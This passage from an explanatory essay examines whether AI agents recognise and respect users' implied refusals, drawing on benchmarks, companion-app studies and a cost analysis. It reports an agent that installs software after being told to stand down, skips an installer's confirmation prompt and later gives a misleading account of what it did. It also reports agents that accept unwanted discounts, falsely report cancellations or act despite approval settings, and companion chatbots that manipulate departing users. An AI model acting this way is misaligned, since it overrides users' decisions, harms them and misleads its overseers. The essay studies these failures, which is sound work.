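2. The reviewing agent tells the main agent to "stand down" because the researcher has decided against the tool. The main agent acknowledges the message.
3. Six hours later, the researcher forwards a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asks for any insights from the day.
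4. The main agent replies that the lab's setup is brittle and that the tool is the solution.
5. The researcher says "continué", which he normally uses to mean "keep talking".
6. The agent answers in Spanish, "With your approval, I will proceed to install", and runs the first command in the same turn.
7. The installer stops to ask for confirmation. The agent runs it again with an option that skips the question, which adds 107 components and overwrites the register of the lab's 17 existing ones.
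8. The agent installs a related program for the whole system, then tries an administrator command, which fails because it lacks permission.
9. Twelve minutes after forwarding the thread, the researcher asks what it is installing and tells it to stop. It stops.

The reviewing agent found and removed the system-wide program about 18 hours later. It missed the 107 components and the damaged register, which a fuller check found three days after the incident.

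### More than a misread word

Cuadros and Maiga accept that "continué" was ambiguous, since it came just after the agent had presented the tool as a solution. But according to the log, the agent hadn't asked whether to install anything, so the researcher had no offer to accept. The agent had also made approval a condition in its own reply. If it had waited for an answer, the researcher could have said no.

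Several other things had to go wrong before one word could cause this much damage.

| Cause | At the laboratory | What might have prevented the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous word | The agent treated "continué" as approval | Waiting for a clear answer |
| Earlier refusal | It existed only as a message between agents | A rule in the software that blocked the installation |
| Conflicting instructions | The agent was to "ask first" when uncertain, but also to "be resourceful before asking" | A clear order of priority |
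| Wide access | Nothing checked the agent's commands | More limits like the one that stopped the administrator command |

The earlier refusal matters most here because it was explicit and the agent had acknowledged the instruction. Even if "continué" had sounded more like a yes, it would have been a weak reason to reverse a decision made the same day.

Even if someone had corrected the agent's interpretation of that one word, it could still have misread the next vague "OK" in the lab. A rule blocking the installation would have worked even if the agent misunderstood, but the researcher would have had to remove it if he changed his mind.

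This case shows that an agent can override a refusal during routine work, without an attacker and without a user pressing it to act, but a single case can't show how often that happens. Cuadros and Maiga found no similar incident in the previous two weeks, but they don't report how often the researcher had used the same filler word. They also can't separate the influence of the forwarded thread from that of the model or the lab's loose controls.

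The agent's own explanations don't settle why it went ahead with the installation. When the researcher stopped it, the agent said it had mistaken "continué" for permission. About 18 hours later, it told the reviewing agent that the installation had failed because some software was missing, and didn't mention that nobody had approved it. When the researcher questioned it afterwards, the agent said it had been looking for a go-ahead and had interpreted the word in the most convenient way. A better test would rerun the saved conversation many times, with and without the thread, and sometimes replace "continué" with an unmistakable "keep talking".

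### Does "cancel it" refuse a discount?

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested what happens when a user leaves a refusal unstated. In simulated conversations, the user asked an agent to cancel a subscription. The company's website first listed what the user would lose, then offered a discount or a one-month pause. To decline both, the agent had to choose "No thanks, I'd rather pay full price elsewhere."

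Liu ran this process in two versions, with 17 models and 1,343 episodes in each. In the first, the user's standing instructions barred the agent from accepting offers, discounts, pauses or downgrades, and no agent accepted one. In the second, Liu removed that rule but kept the request to cancel. Agents then accepted a discount in 58 episodes and a pause in 110, together 12.5% of episodes.

Hardly any of the models were close to that average. Gemma-4-E2B accepted a discount or pause in every episode, Nemotron-3.5-30B in 84% of them, Qwen3.5-2B in 28% and OLMo-3.1-32B in just one. The other 13 models never did. Liu tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the results don't cover the leading commercial assistants.

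Whether these agents ignored an implied refusal depends on what "cancel it" conveys. A user can say "Cancel my gym membership, but if they offer half price, take it" without contradicting herself. So by Grice's test, refusing a discount is at most an implicature of asking to cancel, not part of the request's literal meaning.

There is a good argument that she does imply it. Someone who wanted a lower price would normally ask for one, so a user who asks only to cancel probably doesn't want the subscription at any likely price. But people sometimes start to cancel because they hope for a better deal, and she couldn't have considered an offer she hadn't seen. If she is leaving because the price went up, half price may be exactly what she wanted.

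Even so, she hasn't agreed to the discount. If the agent accepts it, she keeps paying for something she asked to end. A pause is harder to defend because it only postpones the cancellation. If she might like the offer, the agent can tell her about it without accepting it.

Some agents also told users that a subscription was cancelled when it was not. This happened in 184 of the 440 episodes that ended without a cancellation across both versions. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that struggled even with simple cancellations, accounted for 108 of these false reports. The two models that accepted most of the discounts and pauses made only 11 between them. A user who receives such a report has no reason to object until she notices the next charge.

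Agents sometimes went ahead even when users had plainly asked to be consulted. In a separate set of booking tasks, Liu included a user who wasn't sure whether she needed a feature, such as a nonstop flight, and wanted the agent to ask before booking. Agents asked her in only 46% of episodes. In 22% of ordinary bookings, they sent the company a personal detail that the user had wanted to approve first. The company nearly always needed the detail, so the user might well have said yes, but the agent had no permission to assume that.

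Asking more questions didn't necessarily make an agent more reliable. Models that handled more bookings correctly tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions, partly because the weakest models kept repeating themselves.

### Limits the user never mentions

A user can also agree to one thing without agreeing to everything her words might cover. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested whether agents respect such limits in 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. About half the scenarios involve consent.

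| Type of scenario | Number | Example of an unstated requirement | Bears on consent? | GPT-5.2-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | "Delete old documents" doesn't include active projects or files with no backup | Yes | 48.2% |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Before forwarding emails to a supplier, the agent should remove private comments about prices | Yes | 47.8% |
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | A phone silenced for a medical appointment may still need to let emergency contacts through | Mostly no | 51.4% |
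| Accessibility | 33 | Two people sharing a pair of earphones each need the full sound in one ear | No | 42.4% |

A user who asks an agent to delete old documents hasn't agreed to lose the only copy of a current project, so an agent that deletes that copy has exceeded her permission. An agent that sets up her earphones badly has done a poor job, but it hasn't done anything she would have forbidden.

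Divided this way, 102 scenarios concern the limits of permission and 103 mainly concern doing the task well. GPT-5.2-pro passed about 48% of the scenarios in each group, so it was no worse at respecting unstated limits than at the rest of the test.

These scenarios are weak evidence of how well agents recognise reluctance, because the user makes a request without expressing any doubt about it. Many of the agents that failed hadn't looked for the relevant information. In one scenario, 68% of agents understood the request but archived old documents without checking a field that marked some of them as awaiting legal review.

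The best score of 48.3% also doesn't measure how agents perform in daily use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised scenarios to make leading models fail and discarded any that all the models passed. A model had to meet every requirement to pass, and GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of them on average. The agents also couldn't ask the user anything, although a short question would have resolved some of these cases.

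### Users who say goodbye

An app can also recognise what a user wants and try to prevent it. Companion apps offer chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners, and many earn more when people stay longer. In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas calls a goodbye "a very clear instance when the user wants to leave".

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined whether six apps tried to keep a user talking after the user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

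| App | Replies that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%, or 374 of 1,000 replies. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can simply let people leave.

By the researchers' count, only 12 of the 374 manipulative replies carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. Most of the others made sense only as responses to a goodbye. One chatbot asked, "You're leaving already?" Another said it existed only for the user and begged her not to go. Some described grabbing the user by the arm.

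The first of these replies is easier to excuse, because human hosts often protest when guests get up to leave, and both sides know that the guests are still going. Replies suggesting that the user was leaving too soon were the most common type, so some of the 374 may be closer to this ritual than to manipulation. The ritual doesn't excuse grabbing someone's arm, which polite hosts don't usually do. The test ended after one reply, so it couldn't show whether the apps would have accepted a second goodbye.

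These replies kept people talking. In an experiment with 1,161 participants, De Freitas and colleagues had each person chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a neutral farewell, 3.60 after "before you go, I want to say one more thing", 1.59 after the reply about grabbing the user's arm, and 0.93 after the plea not to leave.

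People who kept talking hadn't always changed their minds about leaving. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied again, and in 75.4% the participant repeated that they were leaving. In 42.8%, the participant was polite about it. One person put the chatbot off with "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST", as people do with an unwelcome invitation. So at least some users are indirect even with software that tries to stop them from leaving.

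The promise of "one more thing" worked differently, because everyone in that group who kept talking showed curiosity. Someone who answers "Sure what is it?" has agreed to stay for a moment, so this is closer to persuasion than to ignoring a refusal. However, participants' ratings of how much they would enjoy continuing didn't explain why they stayed. De Freitas (2026), in a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, added that curiosity was less effective at keeping people talking when they perceived an intention to manipulate them.

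Customer annoyance won't reliably stop the practice. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to give up the app, from 0 to 100. The arm-grabbing reply raised the average from 45.6 to 73.8. The average was 43.0 for the "one more thing" reply, which had kept people talking longest.

Other evidence on companions is more mixed. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that kept asking questions when a conversation could have ended naturally. But one companion told a student to enjoy his day and report back in the evening, which at least let him leave. In an example from *CompanionSafe* (2026), a user tells a barman played by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to close his tab and not to talk him into staying, and the barman complies at once. However, that user had ruled out persuasion in advance, as some of Liu's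 users had ruled out discounts.

### Recognising a refusal and respecting it

An assistant fails to recognise a refusal if it responds as though the user hadn't refused. It fails to respect one if it shows that it registered the refusal but still tries to get or do what the user declined. Most of the manipulative companion replies are failures of respect, because a chatbot that asks why someone is leaving so soon must have recognised that they are leaving.

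These two failures need different remedies. Training a model on more examples of indirect refusals may help it recognise them, but it wouldn't make a companion app let people leave. It could even make the problem worse, because an app that detected a user's replies getting shorter could start appealing to her to stay before she had said goodbye.

Both failures may have occurred in the laboratory. The agent misunderstood "continué", or at least treated an unclear word as clear. It had also acknowledged the order to stand down, and later acted against it. Even if it had scored perfectly on a test of implied refusals, it might still have disobeyed that explicit order.

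The subscription results are harder to classify. Gemma-4-E2B never accepted a discount or pause when the user had ruled them out, and always accepted one when she had only asked to cancel. It may have failed to infer that she didn't want either, or it may have been able to infer this but treated only her stated instructions as binding. Researchers could ask the model separately whether a user who writes "please cancel" would want a pause. If it answered no but still accepted pauses, better recognition alone would be unlikely to solve the problem.

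The same difficulty arises in the dispute over whether men misunderstand women's refusals or choose to ignore them. Models are easier to study in this respect because researchers can replay the same conversation with a hint, a plain "no" or no refusal at all, and compare what the model does.

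## What makes a model better or worse at hearing an implied refusal?

Larger models and models trained on more text usually interpret implied meaning better. Later training generally helps too, though some methods have made models worse. Prompting has mainly helped small models. Speech models could use hesitation in a user's voice, but in tests they have mostly followed the words. Nobody seems to have directly tested the suggestion that training a model to be helpful makes it mistake refusals for agreement.

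### Size and stage of training

A language model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers usually then train it to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and to favour the better of two answers (preference training). *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared six models at all three stages.

Each item in the test has a remark and two possible replies. For example, a colleague asks "Are you going to the gym?", and the replies are a plain yes with an explanation and "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker means by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4.1 then compares explanations from two stages of the same model and chooses the one that better captures the speaker's intention.

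| Model | Fine-tuned version beat base | Preference-trained version beat fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73% | 80% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72% | 77% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43% | 92% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 68% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 90% |

Preference training helped all six models, and fine-tuning helped five. Size also mattered, since the larger Llama beat the smaller one 66% of the time even though both were trained on the same text.

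These figures may exaggerate the gains in understanding, because preference training also teaches a model to write explanations that readers like. They are also weak evidence about refusals. Yu and colleagues told the model that wrote the items to avoid opposites such as "yes" and "no", so that each pair of replies would say much the same thing in different ways. A model could therefore do well without having to tell an acceptance from a refusal.

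The yes/no test by Ruis and colleagues, with Juan and the party, is closer to that task. GPT-3, a base model, scored 58% on it. Yu and colleagues gave the same test to newer base models, which scored from 64% (Qwen3-0.6B) to 75.5% (OLMo-2-32B). Size can't be the only influence, because Qwen3-0.6B scored higher than GPT-3 despite being less than a two-hundredth of its size. Qwen3-0.6B was trained on far more text, and some of the newer models may also have seen the test questions in training, since the questions were already public.

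More recent work on training stages mostly concerns how models produce language. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), one model directs another in a building task. Fine-tuning the director often slightly worsened the results, and preference training brought them back up. With a stronger builder, the differences were mostly within the margin of error.

### Practice with implied meaning

Training can also target implied meaning directly. In *PragReST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason about what else the speaker could have said. For example, if Juan wanted to come to the party, he would probably have said "sure", so acceptance is less likely when he mentions work instead.

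The models generated their own training data. Qwen3-14B wrote 6,000 practice questions and discarded the half it rated as less reliable. It then answered the rest with instructions to compare alternative wordings. The researchers trained it on the answers it judged correct, leaving out the instructions. Finally, they rewarded it for further correct answers.

The table shows results for Qwen3-14B on the yes/no test and on questions from Hu and colleagues, whose test includes the latte story.

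| Version | Yes/no test | Hu and colleagues' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 82.7% | 81.7% |
| Preference training on social situations | 83.5% | 77.5% |
| Practice with general advice about implied meaning | 84.3% | 84.6% |
| Practice comparing alternative wordings | 86.5% | 85.8% |
| People | 86.2% | 86.4% |

General practice explains much of the improvement, and the extra gain from comparing alternatives is too small to be sure of. The second row shows that preference training doesn't always help. It also lowered the smaller Qwen3-8B's score on Hu and colleagues' questions from 73.4% to 67.5%. The content of the training examples may matter more than the method.

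Park and colleagues also sorted the errors on those questions. Cases in which the model missed the speaker's purpose fell from 40 to 22, and overly literal readings fell from 30 to 15, but cases in which it inferred more than the story supported did not fall. This kind of training might therefore reduce missed refusals without reducing over-reading.

The tests were all in English, so the method may not teach a model the customs of another language. Examples of a custom can help, as they did when Llama 3 learned taarof, but further training on Japanese text made no reliable difference in EBISU.

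### Telling a model to look for hints

Hota and Jokinen tested a simpler remedy, using the prompt to draw the model's attention to the user's implied intent. They divided messages into three classes: requests for information, such as "Will it rain tomorrow?" from someone planning the day; requests for guidance, such as "I don't know how to start this assignment"; and expressions of feeling, such as "That was surprisingly fun."

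In the researchers' first experiment, larger models interpreted messages with implied meanings more as people did. In the second, participants rated replies written with extra guidance as more relevant and higher in quality than replies written without it. Each participant saw only some of the replies and never the two versions side by side, so the researchers showed selected pairs to new participants, who chose the guided reply more often.

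The guidance may have improved the replies in other ways, and Hota and Jokinen caution that their results don't isolate a model's own ability to understand implicature. None of the three classes covers refusals. A user who says "I don't know how to start" wants more help, whereas one who says "let me think about it" may want less.

In DRInQ, a test that puts the same question in different situations, prompts made much more difference to small models than to larger ones. Arai and Ren told models to avoid conclusions that the situation didn't support, to interpret speakers charitably, or to work through the question, the situation and the speaker's intention in order. On the full set of questions, GPT-5 Nano's score rose from 41% to 73% and GPT-5 Mini's from 71% to 81%, while larger models' scores hardly changed.

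Two of those prompts discourage over-reading, the main problem in DRInQ. They could make an agent worse at recognising refusals, since a charitable reader may take "That sounds lovely, I'll see" as enthusiasm. Asking a model to consider alternative wordings can also make it less accurate if it hasn't been trained to do so. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this had mixed and sometimes harmful effects, because models drew conclusions that were too strong. Results were more reliable when the prompt also told the model to consider what the speaker knew.

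### Hesitation in the voice

Doubtful speakers typically take longer to answer, pause more, talk more slowly and end on a rising pitch, according to research reviewed in *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026). Speech models process the sound itself, but an assistant that first converts speech to text loses most of these cues, and its transcript may even leave out some "ums".

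*Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hesitant voice changes what an assistant does. In one of its 480 scenarios, a user asks for a cheap flight without mentioning that she would rather travel during the day. The assistant suggests an overnight flight. In one version, she replies, "That could work, though I'd prefer to travel during the day." In the other, she says only "That could work…" in a hesitant synthetic voice. To succeed, the assistant has to find the best of 11 options, which usually means asking her more questions.

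These are the average results for two speech models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Qwen2-Audio-7B, when the user's voice carried the objection.

| What the assistant had to go on | Success |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 14.3% |
| Transcript and audio | 15.1% |
| Transcript and the model's own written judgment of whether the matter was settled | 39.6% |
| Transcript and the correct judgment | 40.5% |

The models could evidently detect much of the hesitation. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-Omni correctly classified 85% of the recordings as settled or unsettled, compared with 92% for people. But the audio hardly affected the model's decisions unless it first had to write down a judgment. This resembles the finding that some models recognise conflicting requests when classifying them but don't mention them when replying.

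Stronger models can't make up for not hearing the user's voice. Liu and colleagues gave five text models, including Claude Opus 4.6, only the transcripts, and the models settled on an inferior option in 69.7% of conversations. When the models were also told correctly whether each suggestion had satisfied the user, the rate fell to 26.7%.

Real reluctance is probably harder to detect than the synthetic hesitation in this test. People recognised the synthetic version 92% of the time, while in recorded telephone calls about a third of replies after a long pause were acceptances. The simulated user also stated her firmest objections in words, so the test mostly covers half-hearted agreement. Both speech models are small, and larger ones may use the audio better.

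Other tests suggest the same thing. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) tested six speech models on recordings in which the words and the voice suggested different answers. On average, the models followed the words 78% of the time. In an example from *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), a speaker says angrily that "the party's fantastic", and a model labels the emotion as excitement.

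*Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) found that all the speech models it tested registered tone strongly at the first stage of processing. Some then relied on it, while others judged tone mainly from the words. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) summarises one explanation, which is that developers build speech models from text models, and the text models' reliance on words may carry over. In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made models more responsive to vocal cues by retraining selected layers.

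### Does training for helpfulness make models hear a yes?

Developers reward assistants for completing tasks and satisfying users. A model might therefore learn to treat "maybe" as a yes, because a yes lets it finish the task. This is plausible, but overall accuracy can't test it, because a model could miss more refusals, misread fewer acceptances and still get the same score. A better test would count each kind of error before and after preference training, and include undecided replies. Some replies should also respond to the model's own offers, because the model has no task to finish when it reads a dialogue in which Juan turns down Esther's party invitation.

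The closest evidence comes from *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (Sicilia, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well models predict the way unfinished conversations will end. GPT-4 underestimated the probability of bad endings by about 11 percentage points and Llama-2-chat 70B by about 6. The bad endings included personal attacks, unhappy negotiators and refusals to give to charity. The researchers suggest that preference training may be responsible, because the people who rate answers presumably dislike conflict.

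They didn't compare these models with their base versions or report refusals separately. Llama-2-chat 7B, which had also had preference training, showed almost no such bias. Predicting an ending is also different from interpreting a reply already given. In DRInQ, models sometimes assumed hostility that people didn't see, which is some evidence against a general optimism.

Models do not consistently prefer the word "yes". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no" in English, whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing, and showed no clear pattern in German or Polish. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". Researchers testing the helpfulness hypothesis would therefore need to ask both "Did she accept?" and "Did she decline?"

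*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out a way to compare the rewards for replies that endorse a user's false statement with the rewards for replies that correct it. Researchers could make a similar comparison for implied refusals. Suppose an agent offers to email a user's landlord, and she answers, "Hmm, maybe, let me think about it." If sending the email earned a higher reward than waiting, training would encourage the agent to send it even if it recognised her answer as a refusal.

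### Blunt refusals and gentle corrections

Models' own refusals are usually direct. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the refusals. About 90% were explicit, none of the models hedged, and only 3% of refusals gave an explanation before the "no". More than half offered to help with something else. Apologies appeared in over 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in at most 4% by early 2026.

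People would probably also be blunt if a stranger asked for help with a violent crime, so these refusals don't show how a model would turn down a dinner invitation. Models are much less direct when they correct a user's facts. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave seven models false statements in five languages, often within requests for study materials or academic papers. The models objected to the error in some way in 65.3% of replies to such requests, but nearly half of those objections also included praise or confirmation (29.4% of the replies).

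Most of the Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba replies that objected did so only indirectly. One Hindi reply included एक छोटी सी बात सही करना चाहूँगा (*ek chhoṭī sī bāt sahī karnā chāhūngā*), "I would like to correct one small thing." The researchers link this to high-context communication, but models may also hedge more in languages where their confidence in the facts is lower. In five of the seven models, the Hindi replies also contained the most praise, although earlier research had described compliments as more restrained in South Asian cultures.

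How a model speaks is weak evidence of what it can understand. Developers can train it to refuse harmful requests firmly without changing how it interprets people's excuses. Models nearly stopped apologising in two years, but this doesn't suggest that newer ones no longer understand apologies. The fact that a model corrects users indirectly also doesn't show that it would recognise a user's indirect objection.

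Li and colleagues provide a small example of how the two abilities can differ. They used GPT-5.5 to classify refusals as explicit or implicit, and it agreed with human annotators in 76 of 77 cases. Only four or five of those were implicit, and GPT-5.5 had detailed instructions, so the task was easier than noticing a user's reluctance in the middle of other work.

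## When should an assistant stop, ask or carry on?

An agent that can't tell whether its user has agreed should avoid doing anything it can't undo. It can drop the matter or ask, but asking works only if the user finds it easy to say no. Carrying on makes sense mainly when the action is easy to undo.

### Waiting for an explicit yes

Under the strictest policy, an agent acts only when the user has clearly agreed. The main argument for this is that the agent knows much less about the user than an old friend would, who might be able to tell from "I'll think about it" whether she wants her landlord to receive an email about the boiler. If the agent waits for a clear yes, it won't send the email even if it misunderstands that reply. Developers can also build the rule into the software around the model, which would have stopped the agent that took "continué" as approval.

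European data protection law works in a similar way. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under its preamble, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity don't count as consent. In the Planet49 case (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that leaving a pre-ticked box for cookies unchanged wasn't valid consent, since the user might not have read it. Under the GDPR, people must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

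Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, note that the GDPR also requires organisations to be able to show that they comply. A chat log in which the user typed "hmm, maybe" would be poor proof of consent. But the GDPR covers the use of personal data, and consent is only one of the legal grounds for using it. A contract can be another. The rule about silence therefore doesn't settle whether an agent may send an email, though it is a sensible model for agents to follow.

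The strict policy causes problems because every task includes steps the user never mentions. Someone who asks for an email to her landlord hasn't explicitly agreed to let the agent look up his address or open the tenancy agreement. If the agent requests approval for each step, she may soon stop reading the requests.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee said that agents lose their speed advantage if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true figures may well be higher.

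Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may be reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, is more worrying. In it, 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Letting people write their own rules in advance blocked even fewer of these actions than asking them about each one.

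An explicit yes can therefore satisfy the rule without reflecting much of a decision.

### Guessing, as a tactful friend would

A tactful friend who hears "I'll think about it" would say "of course" and change the subject, which lets the other person decline without having to say so. An assistant that demands a yes or no removes the main benefit of refusing indirectly. An assistant that guesses well also interrupts less, and most people don't want a helper who checks every detail.

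There is some evidence that people's permissions follow patterns that software can learn. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 participants which personal data an imagined assistant could share in various situations. Their system predicted these decisions from each participant's earlier choices and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it made only its most confident predictions. However, sharing data in an imagined situation is a narrower decision than contacting a real landlord.

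But an agent has a task to finish, whereas a friend usually has no interest in hearing a yes. Users may also be unable to tell when an agent is guessing. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set the Claude chatbot's email permission to "Needs approval", but the chatbot sometimes created a draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

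A draft does little harm, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of why it acted as it did. But anyone who chose that setting would have expected to make the decision themselves. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn off the automatic approvals except by removing Claude's access to the tool.

An agent can also infer a refusal too often. If it drops every proposal that gets a lukewarm answer, it will abandon things users wanted. This mistake is hard to notice because the user sees only that nothing happened and may assume she forgot to reply.

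### Asking whenever in doubt

Asking seems an obvious compromise, because a short question can settle what interpretation can't and leaves the decision with the user. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, also summarised by Salerno and colleagues, 48 participants preferred an agent that checked with them during a task to one that checked only at the end, when an early mistake might have ruined all the later work.

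An agent is slightly in doubt about almost everything, so a policy of asking whenever in doubt needs a limit. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tended either to ask constantly or to rely on automatic reviews that users could barely see or control. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, users had to approve every action that had a permission setting and couldn't do so in advance. In its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they couldn't set permissions for the browser at all.

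A question can also put pressure on someone who is trying to refuse politely. The user with the boiler has already avoided saying no once. If the agent replies "So shall I send it?", she has to choose between refusing openly and saying a yes she doesn't mean. People may feel this pressure less with software than with another person, but some will still say yes because it's easier.

### An example with numbers

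Whether an assistant should stop, ask or carry on depends on how likely the user is to be unwilling and how bad each mistake would be. The numbers in this example are invented, so only the method applies to real cases.

Suppose that 30% of users who receive an offer like this one don't want the email sent. Half of these unwilling users answer "I'll think about it". So do 20% of the willing users, who really do want to think. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a user who says this is unwilling:

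P(unwilling | "I'll think about it") = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.15 / 0.29 ≈ 0.52

In a community where 60% of unwilling users and only 10% of willing ones say it, the same words are stronger evidence:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

Now suppose that sending an unwanted email costs 10, because nobody can unsend it. Dropping an email that the user wanted costs 1, and interrupting her with a question costs 0.3. If p is the chance that she is unwilling and she answers questions truthfully, the average costs are:

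- carrying on: 10 × p
- dropping the matter: 1 × (1 − p)
- asking: 0.3

The table shows the results for both values of p and for two variations.

| Situation | Carry on | Drop it | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% chance that she is unwilling | 5.2 | 0.48 | 0.30 | Ask |
| 72% chance that she is unwilling | 7.2 | 0.28 | 0.30 | Drop it |
| 52% chance, but an unwanted act can be undone and costs only 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.30 | Carry on |
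| 52% chance, but half of unwilling users say yes when asked | 5.2 | 0.48 | 2.9 | Drop it |

For an act that can't be undone, asking is the best choice whenever the chance that the user is unwilling is between 3% and 70%. The agent would have to be more than 97% sure that the user was willing before sending the email without asking. An agent that guessed what users want as accurately as Wu and colleagues' system did in its most confident predictions would still fall short of that.

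The choice at 72% is very close. If the question were slightly less annoying, with a penalty of 0.25, asking would be better than dropping the matter.

The third row covers acts such as adding a reminder to the user's own calendar, which she can delete. The people in Salerno and colleagues' study also cared whether they could recover from a mistake. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read permission than other kinds, and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests should show whether the user can reverse an action, since deleting a file with a backup is very different from deleting the only copy.

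But in the third row, the agent also goes ahead when the user is slightly more likely than not to be unwilling. That is hard to accept if the cost of 0.5 covers only the effort of deleting a reminder, because people also dislike having their wishes ignored. If that dislike raised the cost to 0.6, carrying on would cost about 0.31 and asking would again have the lowest cost. The case for carrying on is strongest when the user has asked for the task and her doubts concern only a small detail.

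### When the yes is only polite

In the last row, half of the unwilling users say yes because they don't want to refuse openly, and the agent then sends the email. The average cost of asking becomes:

0.3 + 0.52 × 0.5 × 10 ≈ 2.9

Dropping the matter gives a loss of only 0.48. The figure of one half for the share of unwilling users who give a polite yes is a guess, and may be much too high for conversations with software. But with these losses, asking is worse than dropping the matter as long as that share is above about 3.5%.

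If half of them do, even the yes is weak evidence. Of all the users who say yes, about 35% are unwilling:

(0.52 × 0.5) / (0.52 × 0.5 + 0.48) ≈ 0.35

Dropping emails that users have agreed to send would be a bad general policy, even though on these numbers sending this one would do more harm on average (3.5) than dropping it (0.65). A user whose agent decides she didn't mean her yes has lost control of her own affairs, and the harm of 1 assigned to a dropped email doesn't include that. It is better to change the question so that unwilling users don't have to say yes.

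### How to ask

Offering an easy way out should reduce the number of polite yeses. The agent could say, "I can send this now or leave it in your drafts." The user can then decline by choosing the drafts instead of having to say no. If this wording cut the share of unwilling users who politely say yes from half to one in fifty, the loss from asking would be about 0.40, again lower than the loss from dropping the matter.

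If an agent asks whether to act and the user ignores the question or changes the subject, the agent should take that as "not now" and do nothing. The user can then refuse indirectly, as people do with one another. An agent that announces "I'll send it at six unless you object" makes her refuse openly. Only the user should set up an arrangement like that.

Often the agent doesn't need to ask. If it has saved the draft where the user can find it, a good reply to "I'll think about it" may be "Sure, it's in your drafts." She then loses little even if she did want the email. Suppose dropping a wanted email now has a loss of 0.2 instead of 1. At a 52% chance that she is refusing, the average loss from dropping it falls from 0.48 to about 0.10, well below the 0.3 for asking.

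The agent also shouldn't repeat the question. If one in five users who are still unwilling gives in at each request, almost half will have said yes after three requests (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%), even though none of them wants the email any more than before. New information can justify raising the subject again, such as the landlord writing to ask whether anything needs fixing. So can a custom of refusing at first out of politeness, but one more offer is usually enough, and the user can still accept later because the draft is saved.

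Once a user has refused, the agent has to work out how much she has ruled out. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees was debugging a program with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and turned down several of its requests. After a while it stopped asking but kept working, and he felt that it had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do". He couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limits he had set. Users sometimes want the agent to find another method, so Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach.

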